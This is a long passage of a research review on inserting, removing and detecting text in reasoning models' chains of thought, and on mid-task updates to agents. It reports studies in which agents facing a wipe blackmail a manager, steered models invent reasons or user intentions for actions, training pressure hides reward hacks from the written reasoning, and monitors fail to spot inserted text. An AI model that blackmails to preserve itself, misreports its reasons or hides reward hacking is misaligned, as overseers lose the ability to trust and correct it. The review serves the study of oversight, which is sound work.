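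But random insertion may have won partly because it tended to come early, so it was not a clean test of bad timing. The researchers capped the number of insertions per run, and the program could insert from the first word onwards. If the gaps average 10% of the trace, a single permitted insertion has about a 63% chance of falling in the first tenth and an 86% chance of falling in the first fifth. A detector can't trigger an insertion until the model has written a suspicious word, which may be much later.

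The methods also inserted different amounts of text. Random insertion reached its cap in most runs, while targeted substitution acted only when a listed phrase appeared. In the blackmail setting, the researchers varied the average gap between insertions from 12% of the trace to 3% and saw little change. But if the cap still applied, a smaller gap would mostly have moved the insertions earlier rather than added more, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of repetition.

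### Removed ideas that return

According to the researchers, regeneration fails because a model heading towards blackmail expresses the same plan in other words. *Thought Branches* describes a way to measure how persistently an idea returns.

The method starts by cutting a trace just before a chosen sentence and having the model continue 100 times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original, and others begin with something different. The importance of sentence i is the difference this makes to the outcome:

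importance(i) = D_KL[ P(outcome | a different idea at i) ‖ P(outcome | original sentence at i) ]

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

Regenerating only once can make an important sentence look unimportant, because the new text may repeat its claim. Suppose the coding agent writes that the tax rate is set in `tax_old.py`, and a researcher cuts that sentence and regenerates from there. If the new text makes the same claim three sentences later, the agent would still edit the wrong file. The resilience metric counts how many rounds of regeneration it takes before the claim stops reappearing. After each round, a program finds the sentence in the new text closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, the program cuts there and regenerates again. The researchers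 then recalculate the sentence's importance from continuations in which the claim never reappeared.

They applied this to four open-weight models in a blackmail scenario in which an email agent learns that a manager named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Statements about the agent's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome much more.

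This supports the explanation for why regeneration did so little in the editing comparison. Removing the word "leverage" deletes only one expression of a plan, and a detector that matches phrases will miss paraphrases. Regenerating until the idea itself is gone might work better, but it requires so much computation that it is more suitable for analysing finished traces than for steering a live agent.

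### The overseer's sentence and the model's own

Resampling can also add an idea. A second experiment in *Thought Branches* tried to deter blackmail and whistleblowing with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical considerations, suggested a pause or otherwise questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were hand-written, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different trace. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those close in meaning to the one they wanted.

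The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, whatever their source. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The pattern was similar for insertions at the most influential points in the trace and at random points.

The model's immediate reactions to hand-written and resampled sentences differed far less. In the blackmail scenario, a plan shift followed 65% of hand-written sentences and 67% of resampled ones, compared with 79% and 87% in the whistleblowing scenario. So hand-written sentences often shifted the plan without changing the outcome, and the shift could be in the wrong direction. In one trace, a hand-written question about whether this was the right approach moved the model from considering Kyle's passcode to considering exploiting his affair.

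Since the model has no record of who wrote a sentence, the resampled sentences must have differed from the others in content or position. One of them, "However, that's speculative", refers to the claim just before it, while the hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. Resampling can also produce a doubt only where the model has some chance of expressing one, and the model may be easiest to sway at those points.

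Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models are only slightly able to tell when someone has altered their reasoning. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models notice foreign text and discount it. Unexpected text may still steer less well. *Chain-of-Thought Injection as an Inference-Time Safety Intervention* reports preliminary evidence that safety reminders work better when the model finds them less surprising. But surprise can't be the whole explanation, because in *Thought Branches*, sentences that an agent wrote with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

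The advantage of the model's own text may not extend to other tasks. On maths problems, hand-written sentences shifted the model's plan more often than resampled ones (65% against 55%).

### Why the two sets of results differ

On-policy text appears to fail in the editing comparison and work in *Thought Branches*, mostly because the two studies used regeneration for different purposes. The editing comparison used it to remove a phrase, which gives the model no new reason to change course, while *Thought Branches* used it to add a new consideration. Off-policy text shows the opposite pattern, appearing to work in the editing comparison but not in *Thought Branches*.

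The results for hand-written text in the blackmail scenarios conflict, and the wording is a likely cause. Many of the hand-written sentences in *Thought Branches* were vague, such as "Wait, let me think about this more carefully," while some of the text inserted in the editing comparison stated a conclusion. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that phrases such as "Wait, think again" failed to redirect harmful reasoning, while "Wait, think safely" succeeded. Inserted text may need to mention the specific concern instead of only telling the model to reconsider.

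*Thought Branches* appears to have measured one insertion at a time, so a model that recovered from it did not face another, while the editing researchers allowed several. The starting points also differed. The *Thought Branches* traces had all ended in blackmail, so they may have been harder than average to turn around.

The choice of model is a weaker explanation, since both studies used versions of DeepSeek R1 in a blackmail scenario, although *Thought Branches* also used three other models. The outcome measure matters a lot within *Thought Branches*, where hand-written sentences look almost as effective as resampled ones when judged by shifts in the model's plan, but nearly useless when judged by its final behaviour. The measure can't explain why the two studies conflict, though, because both scored final behaviour.

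### A hint that outlasts its removal

Steering text can keep working after someone deletes it. In a third experiment, *Thought Branches* gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. The experiment used 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points, and one trace per question that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

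They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the opening sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the original reasoning. The more they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

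Because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, the later passages were bound to favour it. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar curve. But the experiment does show that the hint's influence was in the text the model wrote after reading it. An overseer who deletes a mistaken instruction should also consider deleting the reasoning that followed.

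The kind of hint seems to affect when this influence builds up. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applied the same method to hints that offered misleading evidence and hints that only named an answer. The hinted answer reached a probability of 0.5 about 35% of the way through the trace after an evidence hint, compared with 72% after an answer hint. The experiment had no matching traces without hints, so some of the later rise may be ordinary commitment near the end of a trace.

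### What a trigger saves

The editing comparison measured only whether the steering succeeded, not how much random insertion worsens runs that need no steering. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for safety reminders.

Their method uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and H is close to zero when one token is almost certain. A program calculates H at the end of each line of reasoning and, if H is below 0.5, inserts a reminder to consider whether the request is harmful. The default limit is one reminder per trace. The table gives percentages for DeepSeek-R1 7B.

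| Placement of the reminder | Responses to harmful requests judged safe | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Always in the reasoning | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
| In the reasoning when entropy is low | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |

Inserting the reminder every time gave the best protection, but it made the model refuse almost a third of harmless requests and solve fewer maths problems. Using the trigger reduced these side effects but gave less protection. Raising the limit from one reminder to four increased the share of safe responses to 97% and the share of harmless requests refused to 24.4%.

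These results don't establish that low entropy marks a good moment to insert a reminder. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has locked in a decision, because entropy was lowest just before the model questioned itself unprompted. But such passages often begin with "Wait", so the low entropy could just mean that the next word was predictable. The trigger may also have helped only because it inserted fewer reminders. Testing the same number of reminders at random points would settle this, but they compared the trigger only with fixed placements.

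They also tested reminders that the model wrote for each request. With these, 68% of responses were safe, compared with 90% for the fixed phrases. The model's reminders were often ambiguous because the harmful request had influenced them. An overseer who uses the model's own words to make guidance fit in may therefore carry over the problem she is trying to correct.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found a similar trade-off with safety reminders. Inserting them either reduced successful attacks but increased refusals of harmless requests, or had little effect. In 22 of 24 comparisons, it also reduced how often the model switched between complying and refusing as it reasoned. The reminders seem to have made the model commit to one or the other more than they encouraged deliberation.

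### What the success of random insertion implies

In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, the same sentence had less effect when inserted later in the trace. This counts against reading the editing comparison as evidence that timing hardly matters. *SafeCompass* (2026) reports that insertions at the same position work inconsistently across attacks, so the best position may depend on the trace's content as well as its length.

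Another reading is that good moments for inserting text exist but the detectors missed them. The detector errors in the refusal setting and the better results from targeted substitution on reward hacking support this. So does *ReasoningGuard* (2025), which used the model's attention to choose where to insert a safety phrase. In its tests, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than rule-based triggers, which either protected less well or caused excessive refusals.

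Repetition could also make up for bad timing, because several scattered insertions are more likely to include a useful one. The gain from four reminders in Kim and colleagues' experiments fits this, but those reminders all followed the same trigger. For now, poor detectors and the early placement of the random insertions seem the most likely explanations.

An experiment could separate these readings by holding the text and the number of insertions constant and varying only the placement. The researchers would need three kinds of position:

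- **Detected:** where the detector fires in that trace.
- **Borrowed:** where the detector fired in a different trace, as a fraction of its length. This keeps the insertions equally early or late but breaks their link to what the model has just written.
- **Best-known:** where the inserted sentence has the largest effect. To find it, the researchers would try every candidate position in a saved trace, sample many continuations with and without the sentence, and then confirm the winner on fresh continuations.

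They would run each version with one insertion and with four.

| Explanation | Expected result with one insertion | Expected result with four insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Timing hardly matters | All three placements do equally well | All three do equally well |
| The detector is poor | Best-known beats detected, which does no better than borrowed | The same order remains |
| Repetition makes up for bad timing | Best-known beats borrowed | The gap mostly closes |

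More than one explanation could be true, and the sizes of the gaps would then show how much each contributes. A fourth condition with insertions spread evenly over the whole trace would show how much of random insertion's success came from inserting text early. The test should also include runs that need no steering, because a method that inserts text everywhere would harm those runs.

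## Whether the written reasoning still explains the action

Suppose an overseer pauses the coding agent, inserts "Wait, I should check which file the program imports" into its reasoning, and lets it continue. The agent checks, abandons `tax_old.py` and fixes `tax.py`. A colleague who reads the trace the next day would think the agent caught its own mistake.

Whether the trace misleads him depends on whether the inserted sentence caused the switch, whether the agent cites that sentence as its reason, and whether a reader could tell that someone else wrote it. The agent may credit the more recent date on `tax.py` even though the sentence caused the switch, or it may repeat the sentence but switch for some other reason.

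### Whether inserted text causes the action

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false steps into the reasoning of six open-weight models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions. Some steps moved every answer to a different letter. Others changed the content of the option the model had originally chosen, so that it was no longer correct. The researchers wrote each kind either as an ordinary step beginning "Let me check the options again" or as a revision presented as a reliable external correction that had just arrived. They placed the steps near the start, in the middle and near the end of the reasoning.

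A second language model then judged whether the continuation followed the false step or explicitly corrected it. A model that followed the step should have changed its conclusion to fit, while one that corrected it should have kept its original conclusion. The table shows the percentage of cases where the conclusion matched the model's treatment of the step, averaged here over the six models.

| Inserted step | Graduate-level science questions | Factual recall questions |
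|---|---|---|
| Options relabelled, ordinary step | 38 | 40 |
| Options relabelled, revision | 57 | 72 |
| Chosen option altered, ordinary step | 54 | 68 |
| Chosen option altered, revision | 63 | 68 |

These figures measure how well the lines after an insertion indicate its effect, not how often the model follows it. A model that rejected every false step and kept its answer would score 100%. The low figures mean that those lines are a poor guide to the insertion's effect. In one case, QwQ-32B read the relabelled options, made no comment, and went on using the original letters. In another, it rejected the altered options, pointing out that the user had already supplied the options, and then changed its answer.

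Xiong and colleagues suggest that revisions did better because they prompt the model to re-evaluate, whereas a model can overlook an ordinary step. The wording may also explain the difference, since only the revisions cited a supposedly reliable outside source. The judge's instructions also differed slightly between the two forms. Every inserted step was false, so without a harmless insertion, like the neutral sentence in the grid world, the experiment can't show how often a conclusion changes just because the text has changed.

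Models that followed a false step were more likely to change their conclusion accordingly if the step came early, and models that corrected one were more likely to return to their original conclusion if it came late. Both results fit the earlier evidence and are what one would expect if the accumulated text pulls the model back towards the answer that text already supports.

The same study also addresses a question the grid-world experiment left open, whether forcing an answer overstates the effect of a sentence that asserts a conclusion. The researchers added an unsupported statement that a wrong option was the best answer to the end of finished traces, then either made the model answer at once or let it write an explanation first. On the science questions, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong option in 40% of cases when it had to answer at once and in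 17% when it could explain first. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 77% and 23%. QwQ-32B was an exception, at 12% and 17%. For most of these models, then, forcing an immediate answer greatly overstated the effect of the inserted conclusion.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, may weaken this kind of control further. Skywork-OR1, which its developers trained this way from the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, matched the altered conclusion less often than that model did (30% against 41% on the science questions, and 50% against 82% on the recall questions). Ignoring an unsupported wrong answer is sensible, but it means that the model's answer can disagree with the last line of its reasoning.

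All of this concerns answers to questions, but *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested physical actions, using a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller, DeepThinkVLA, is a 2.9-billion-parameter model that receives a camera image and a written instruction. It writes a short piece of reasoning, produces the next ten movements, and repeats this until the task ends. The researchers could therefore corrupt the instruction and the reasoning separately. A corrupted instruction might tell the robot to turn on the cream cheese box instead of the stove.

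They ran ten tasks, with 600 episodes in each condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning before each batch of movements | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The controller's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The controller's own, edited to name the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The controller's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct reasoning, injected | 59.3% |

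The last two rows use the same instruction, and the injected reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. The camera image can't explain the gain, because the scene was compatible with all ten goals and only the injected text specified the right one. This is some of the clearest evidence that text placed in a model's reasoning can cause an action.

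The repair was only partial. Before running this condition, the researchers predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below the level with everything correct, but it ended up 38 points below. The wrong instruction remained in the input, so it may have kept directing the robot towards the wrong object. The conflict between that instruction and the correct reasoning may also have lowered success. Some of the gain may come from removing the wrong reasoning rather than from supplying the right reasoning. A run with no reasoning would show whether it does.

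The experiment also does not show how long one correction lasts, because the researchers injected fresh reasoning before every batch of ten movements. The injected text fit its setting unusually well because the controller had generated it from the current camera image and the correct instruction. A sentence written by an overseer would rarely fit as well.

How much the reasoning controls the action seems to depend on whether the task needs it. In an earlier version of the simulator, Trinh and colleagues edited the reasoning to name the wrong objects in four groups of tasks. Success fell by 19 points where the robot could learn what to do only from the words, and by 3 to 6 points where the scene revealed more of the answer. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026), a pilot study, is consistent with this. It replaced the activations for a model's written reasoning with activations from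 a run without written reasoning, and often found little change in the likelihood of the answer, especially in question answering. When the reasoning has so little effect, a sentence added to it would also have little effect, even if it were well placed.

### Whether the model reports the cause

A sentence can cause an action without appearing in the model's explanation of it. The hint experiments in *Thought Branches* used traces in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. In a replication across 11 models, Arav Dhoot found that models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. Guidance that names a file is therefore more likely to go unmentioned than guidance the agent has to work through.

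Two other studies examine what models write when the cause of an action lies outside the text. Both edit activations instead of inserting a sentence that the model could read and cite, so their results apply only indirectly to an overseer's guidance.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model decides to call a tool before it reasons about the choice. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first reasoning token. On two benchmarks, the classifier predicted the eventual decision with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its predictions became less reliable about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered. In more than 80% of cases, the prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end.

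Tool decisions therefore resemble the recall questions that Boppana and colleagues tested, where the final answer was usually available from the start. But a decision can be predictable without being fixed. Some prompts offered no suitable tool, so the classifier may have partly detected which cases were easy.

To test for causation, the researchers averaged the activations that preceded tool calls and subtracted the average for cases without one:

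v = μ(tool call) − μ(no tool call)

They then added or subtracted a multiple of v while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. According to the abstract, this reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering and reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

Two language models acted as judges and compared the reasoning before and after steering. The table shows the number of reversed decisions for which both judges chose the same description, totaled across the two steered models and two benchmarks.

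| Main change in the reasoning | Steered towards a tool call | Steered away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, settings or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged or re-evaluated at length | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |

One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Such rationalisation was the main pattern when the researchers steered the models towards a tool call. When they steered the models away from one, the text more often showed hesitation, which gives a reader some sign that the decision was unsettled.

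The reasoning may still have influenced these decisions. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on. On one benchmark, the strongest steering produced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. The steering was active while the model wrote, so it could have distorted the reasoning. The invented reasons could then have helped cause the action, even though they explain it badly.

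In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) edited activations only at the end of the prompt, then let the model write without further steering. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone might receive activations recorded as it prepared to write one about a quark. Ou tested six open-weight models with eight pairs of topics and sometimes added a warning to the prompt.

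Without a warning, the models almost always wrote as if the user had asked for the injected topic. When Ou made them quote the request, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic. Warnings barely helped. Even when the prompt explicitly repeated the true topic, only 3% of haikus were about that topic alone, and with vaguer warnings no more than 4% were.

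In one 7-billion-parameter model, Ou also counted how often the reasoning explained the mismatch with an invented story about the user. These stories appeared in 8% of traces after a vague warning that something was off, 33% after an instruction to reread the request, and 46% after a warning that named the true topic. More explicit evidence of the error led to more of these stories but hardly any more correct poems. In one trace, the model decided that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to an antibiotic, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics.

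In a control experiment, the wrong topic appeared as ordinary text in the prompt, and the same kind of warning corrected it. The resistance to correction therefore seems to come from the activation edit, and it may not apply to a mistaken sentence that an overseer inserts and later retracts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that an appended retraction failed, but that study transplanted a long passage of reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately.

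In both activation studies, the models gave plausible reasons for actions that the researchers knew had a different cause. This is a reason to distrust fluent explanations after someone inserts a sentence, too, although neither study measured how often the problem occurs in that case. Training can also reduce what a model mentions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During that run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

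### Whether anyone can pick out the inserted text

Even if an agent's reasoning cites the inserted sentence, a later reader may mistake that sentence for the agent's own idea. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether models, rather than people, can tell inserted sentences from the agent's own.

Napa and colleagues tested four open-weight models with between 117 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. They altered half of the traces and told the models that someone might have tampered with their reasoning. The models' accuracy at detecting the changes was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three sets of questions, most results stayed near chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Without the warning, the models never commented on such changes.

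The models' ability to notice an added sentence depended heavily on its content. In one test, the researchers told the models that a sentence had been added and asked them to find it. The models located a sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of traces on a set of academic questions. In a separate test of whether the models could detect tampering, accuracy fell below chance when the researchers replaced the rainforest sentence with one that concerned the problem but did not follow from the previous step. Useful guidance is normally about the task, so it should resemble the second kind of sentence more than the first.

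Models judged another model's trace about as well as their own. This suggests that a monitoring model reading the agent's log would have similar trouble, and that the successes came from noticing oddities in the argument rather than from familiarity with the model's own writing.

Napa and colleagues suspected that closed frontier models would do better, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They built a set of harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model consistently preferred one option. They then wrote reasoning that leaned towards the other option, cut it off mid-sentence and had the model continue it. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of the earlier text.

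Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tampered and untampered text) of 67.6%. It never disowned untampered text, so it must have recognised about 35% of the tampered reasoning. In 48.6% of cases, it returned to its own preference or at least moved away from the inserted one. The table combines the two measures. Its 11% and 25% figures come directly from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the paper's totals.

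| | Accepted the text as its own | Said that the text was not its own |
|---|---|---|
| Continued towards the inserted preference | About 40% | 11% |
| Moved away from it | 25% | About 24% |

In about half of the cases where the model resisted the inserted text, it did not identify the text as foreign. Across all the models and types of tampering, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference.

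This implies that whether an agent follows an overseer's suggestion depends more on what the suggestion recommends than on how well it imitates the agent's style. The result could also help explain why resampled sentences worked better than handwritten ones in *Thought Branches*, if their advantage came from saying something the model was already inclined to accept.

The figures for Opus 4.5 need some care because Wang and colleagues couldn't write into Claude's real reasoning, which is closed to customers, and instead put the text in a visible block marked as thinking. Outsiders can't repeat this version of the test on later Claude models, which reject prefilled replies. The results also depended on the wording of the question, and Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the tampered reasoning with the most helpful wording.

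Results from longer agent runs are harder to interpret. Some models were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of the coding runs, including most of its own successful ones. In some transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of tampering. A model that correctly disowns a passage may therefore be responding to poor results or a software artefact, in which case an overseer would learn little from its answer about who wrote the passage.

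When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did.

Text that a model did not write can affect it even when its output never mentions that text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how models continue their own responses and those of other models. In each of the five models in the main comparison, next-token entropy was lower when the model continued its own text. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was absent in the base model they tested, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

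A large model's predictions therefore depend on whether the text resembles its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models can report tampering when asked, but through a separate mechanism that becomes active only just before the model answers. That would explain why resistance and detection so easily occur without each other. Their experiments used whole responses, however, and a single inserted sentence may be too short to produce a measurable change.

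### Silent and labelled guidance

These results suggest a tradeoff between steering an agent and keeping an accurate record of its reasoning. A sentence that the agent absorbs without comment may steer it well, but the overseer's idea then appears in the trace as the agent's own. Labeling the sentence as the overseer's keeps the record accurate but may lead the agent to distrust the guidance.

Some evidence supports the worry about labels. Wang and colleagues found that warning models about possible tampering made them resist inserted text more often but also disown more text that nobody had altered. Wu and colleagues saw related self-doubt in models that received genuine updates. But Wang's tests differed from honest labeling in that the warning told models the text might be illegitimate, and the inserted text argued against the model's own preference. An honest label saying that the developer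 has added a correction gives the model a reason to trust it.

Recognising foreign text doesn't necessarily lead a model to reject it either. In another version of the test, Wang and colleagues wrote the opening words of Opus 4.5's answer instead of its reasoning. The model disowned those words but still continued in the same direction in 28% of cases. It resisted without disowning them in only 12%. The revisions that Xiong and colleagues inserted also announced an outside source. In nearly every comparison, the models' conclusions were at least as consistent with how they treated those steps as with how they treated unannounced ones. This suggests that an announcement need not make the reasoning less coherent, though it doesn't show that the models followed the announced steps more often.

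The label therefore seems to be less of a drawback than the dilemma implies, although none of these experiments inserted the same helpful sentence with and without an honest label. Until someone makes that comparison, an overseer has little reason to disguise her guidance as the agent's own thought, especially if she needs an accurate record.

She can also keep that record outside the reasoning by having the harness log each inserted sentence, its position and its author without showing the log to the agent. A reader with the log can then tell the inserted sentences from the agent's own, however well they blend in.

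A log doesn't show what the injected sentence later influenced. A colleague could delete the sentence about imports and still be left with several paragraphs it had shaped, as with the deleted hint in *Thought Branches*. Whatever reason the agent gives, measuring how much the sentence changed its action would require repeated runs from the point of insertion, with and without the sentence.

The conversation records messages sent between steps as coming from the user or the developer, which avoids part of the problem. The agent may still leave them out of its later reasoning or give a different reason for what it does.

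## Supplying missing information or a new instruction partway through a task

Most of the inserted text in the experiments so far pushed a model towards an answer or asked it to think again. An overseer may also want to supply a missing fact or change the task. Suppose the developer remembers, while the agent is editing `tax.py`, that the new tax rate applies only to invoices dated after 1 April. If she tells the agent at once, it can include the date check as it writes the code, but if she tells it an hour later, it may have to rework code and tests that assume a single rate.

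The harm from the delay depends on how much of the finished work rests on the wrong assumption, whether the agent can redo that work, and whether it accepts the message as true. Getting the message accepted was a serious obstacle in experiments on single reasoning traces.

### New facts inside the reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested how models handle late information in maths and programming problems. They had GPT-5 alter each problem and write an update that restored the original version, then reviewed every pair themselves. One altered problem asked for the least perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 units and a third side of prime length. The update changed the two sides to 8 units, allowed any whole number for the third, and asked for the greatest perimeter. Without the updates, the models almost never gave the original answers, so they were not simply recalling solutions from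 their training data.

A bare update in the middle of the reasoning often failed, and it failed more often when it came later. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, even though the system prompt told the models to expect and use updates. The researchers call the main cause self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues with the original problem. In one programming task, the update corrected the lowest score a jury could award from 0 to 1. The model reread the problem, found the 0 there, and went back and forth over which value was right. For interruptions at the 30% point, the researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to self-doubt. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed little of it.

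In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models also paused to check a correct step from another model, but then accepted it. Such a step passes a check against the problem statement, but an update contradicts the statement, so the same checking makes models less likely to accept the update.

Wu and colleagues largely removed the problem by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice. Before the update, they added text identifying it as coming from the user. After it, they added "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", followed by a statement that the reasoning needed revising and a lead-in to the revised version. Accuracy recovered fully on the two easier sets of maths problems and partly on competition maths and programming. A paraphrase of the added text worked equally well.

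After a bare update, the context contains two incompatible statements, and all the reasoning so far supports the older one. The added text probably helps because it settles that conflict and begins a new derivation, which the model is then most likely to continue. The researchers did not test the added sentences separately, and starting the derivation may help as much as vouching for the update. The text also falsely claims that the model has verified the update, and this claim would presumably make a hostile update more persuasive too.

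This recovery changes how to interpret the 60% loss, because it shows that on the easier problems the models could still use a late update once they accepted it. On harder problems, accuracy still tended to fall as the update came later, even with the added sentences and longer reasoning. GPT-OSS was an exception in programming, where its accuracy stayed level wherever the update came. Its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the usual length, so continuing after a late update took much less reasoning than starting again.

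Wu and colleagues also tried closing the unfinished reasoning and supplying the update as a new user turn. This worked slightly less well than placing the update inside the reasoning with a sentence vouching for it, but better than placing it there without one. The user message had no vouching sentence, so it differed from the vouched-for update in both placement and wording. The new turn also required the models to start a second block of reasoning, and Qwen3 often got the format wrong. A plain user message may therefore work better on a model trained to reason in several blocks.

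The other two failures in the study occurred after instructions about time. Models told to stop reasoning and answer often kept reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, stopping early produced answers up to ten times the normal length, and in programming tasks the reasoning sometimes continued in code comments. Cutting the reasoning short may therefore save less time than an overseer expects.

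When asked to hurry but allowed to continue, the model sometimes panicked, defined as closing its reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space. In one case, GPT-OSS had correctly counted 115 winning lottery draws before the request, then rushed the last division, wrote 105 instead of 115, and got the answer wrong. On competition maths, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 27% of cases when the request came at the 10% point, 31% at 30%, and only 5% at 90%. Requests to hurry therefore did more damage early, probably because more necessary reasoning was left to skip. Factual updates showed the opposite pattern. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version, at 53% against 31%.

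### Updates during a web task

An agent that acts on the world may have to revise its actions as well as its reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. The user's first request left something out, contained a mistake, or included a detail that the user later withdrew. By default, a follow-up message arrived 60% of the way through the run, based on the length of the agent's uninterrupted attempt. For comparison, the researchers also scored runs without the message against the final version of the request.

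When the message supplied an omitted requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks, compared with 22 without it. With success as the target behaviour, E = (91 − 22) / 165 = 0.42. The message turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure. Across the six models, it turned between 27 and 70 failures into successes and between one and five successes into failures. Some of the new failures could be due to chance, because each comparison uses one run with the message and one without. Every message was correct and necessary, so these figures provide little evidence about how often a mistaken overseer would make things worse.

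Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. If the first request contained a mistake, most of the models almost never succeeded without the correction. Messages withdrawing a detail made the least difference, because the agents often satisfied the final request without them, and they mainly helped the agents finish sooner. Adapting increased the amount of text the agents wrote more than the number of actions they took. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 44% more tokens on average after an added requirement, but took almost the same number of actions.

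Two benchmarks from October 2026 apply this kind of test to coding. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests whether agents adapt when something relevant changes while they work, such as when a constraint is disclosed or the goal is revised. Each of its 120 scenarios must leave at least one valid way to finish the task after the change, which excludes changes that come too late to act on. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares giving agents all the requirements at the start with giving them in stages, with and without user reports of faults.

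### A bound on the value of late information

Measuring how much delay hurts performance requires delivering the same fact at several points in a task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 task variants, four models and over 6,000 runs. Each variant lacks one or more pieces of information about the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or the background context.

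Partway through the task, a user message supplied the missing information, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The researchers sent the message at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model took when it had full instructions. In other runs, the model received the information at the start or never received it.

They also proposed a limit on what late information can achieve. Let V(0) be the rise in success from having the information at the start, V(t) the rise from receiving it at time t, and C(t) the share of the relevant actions that the agent has already committed. Then

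V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

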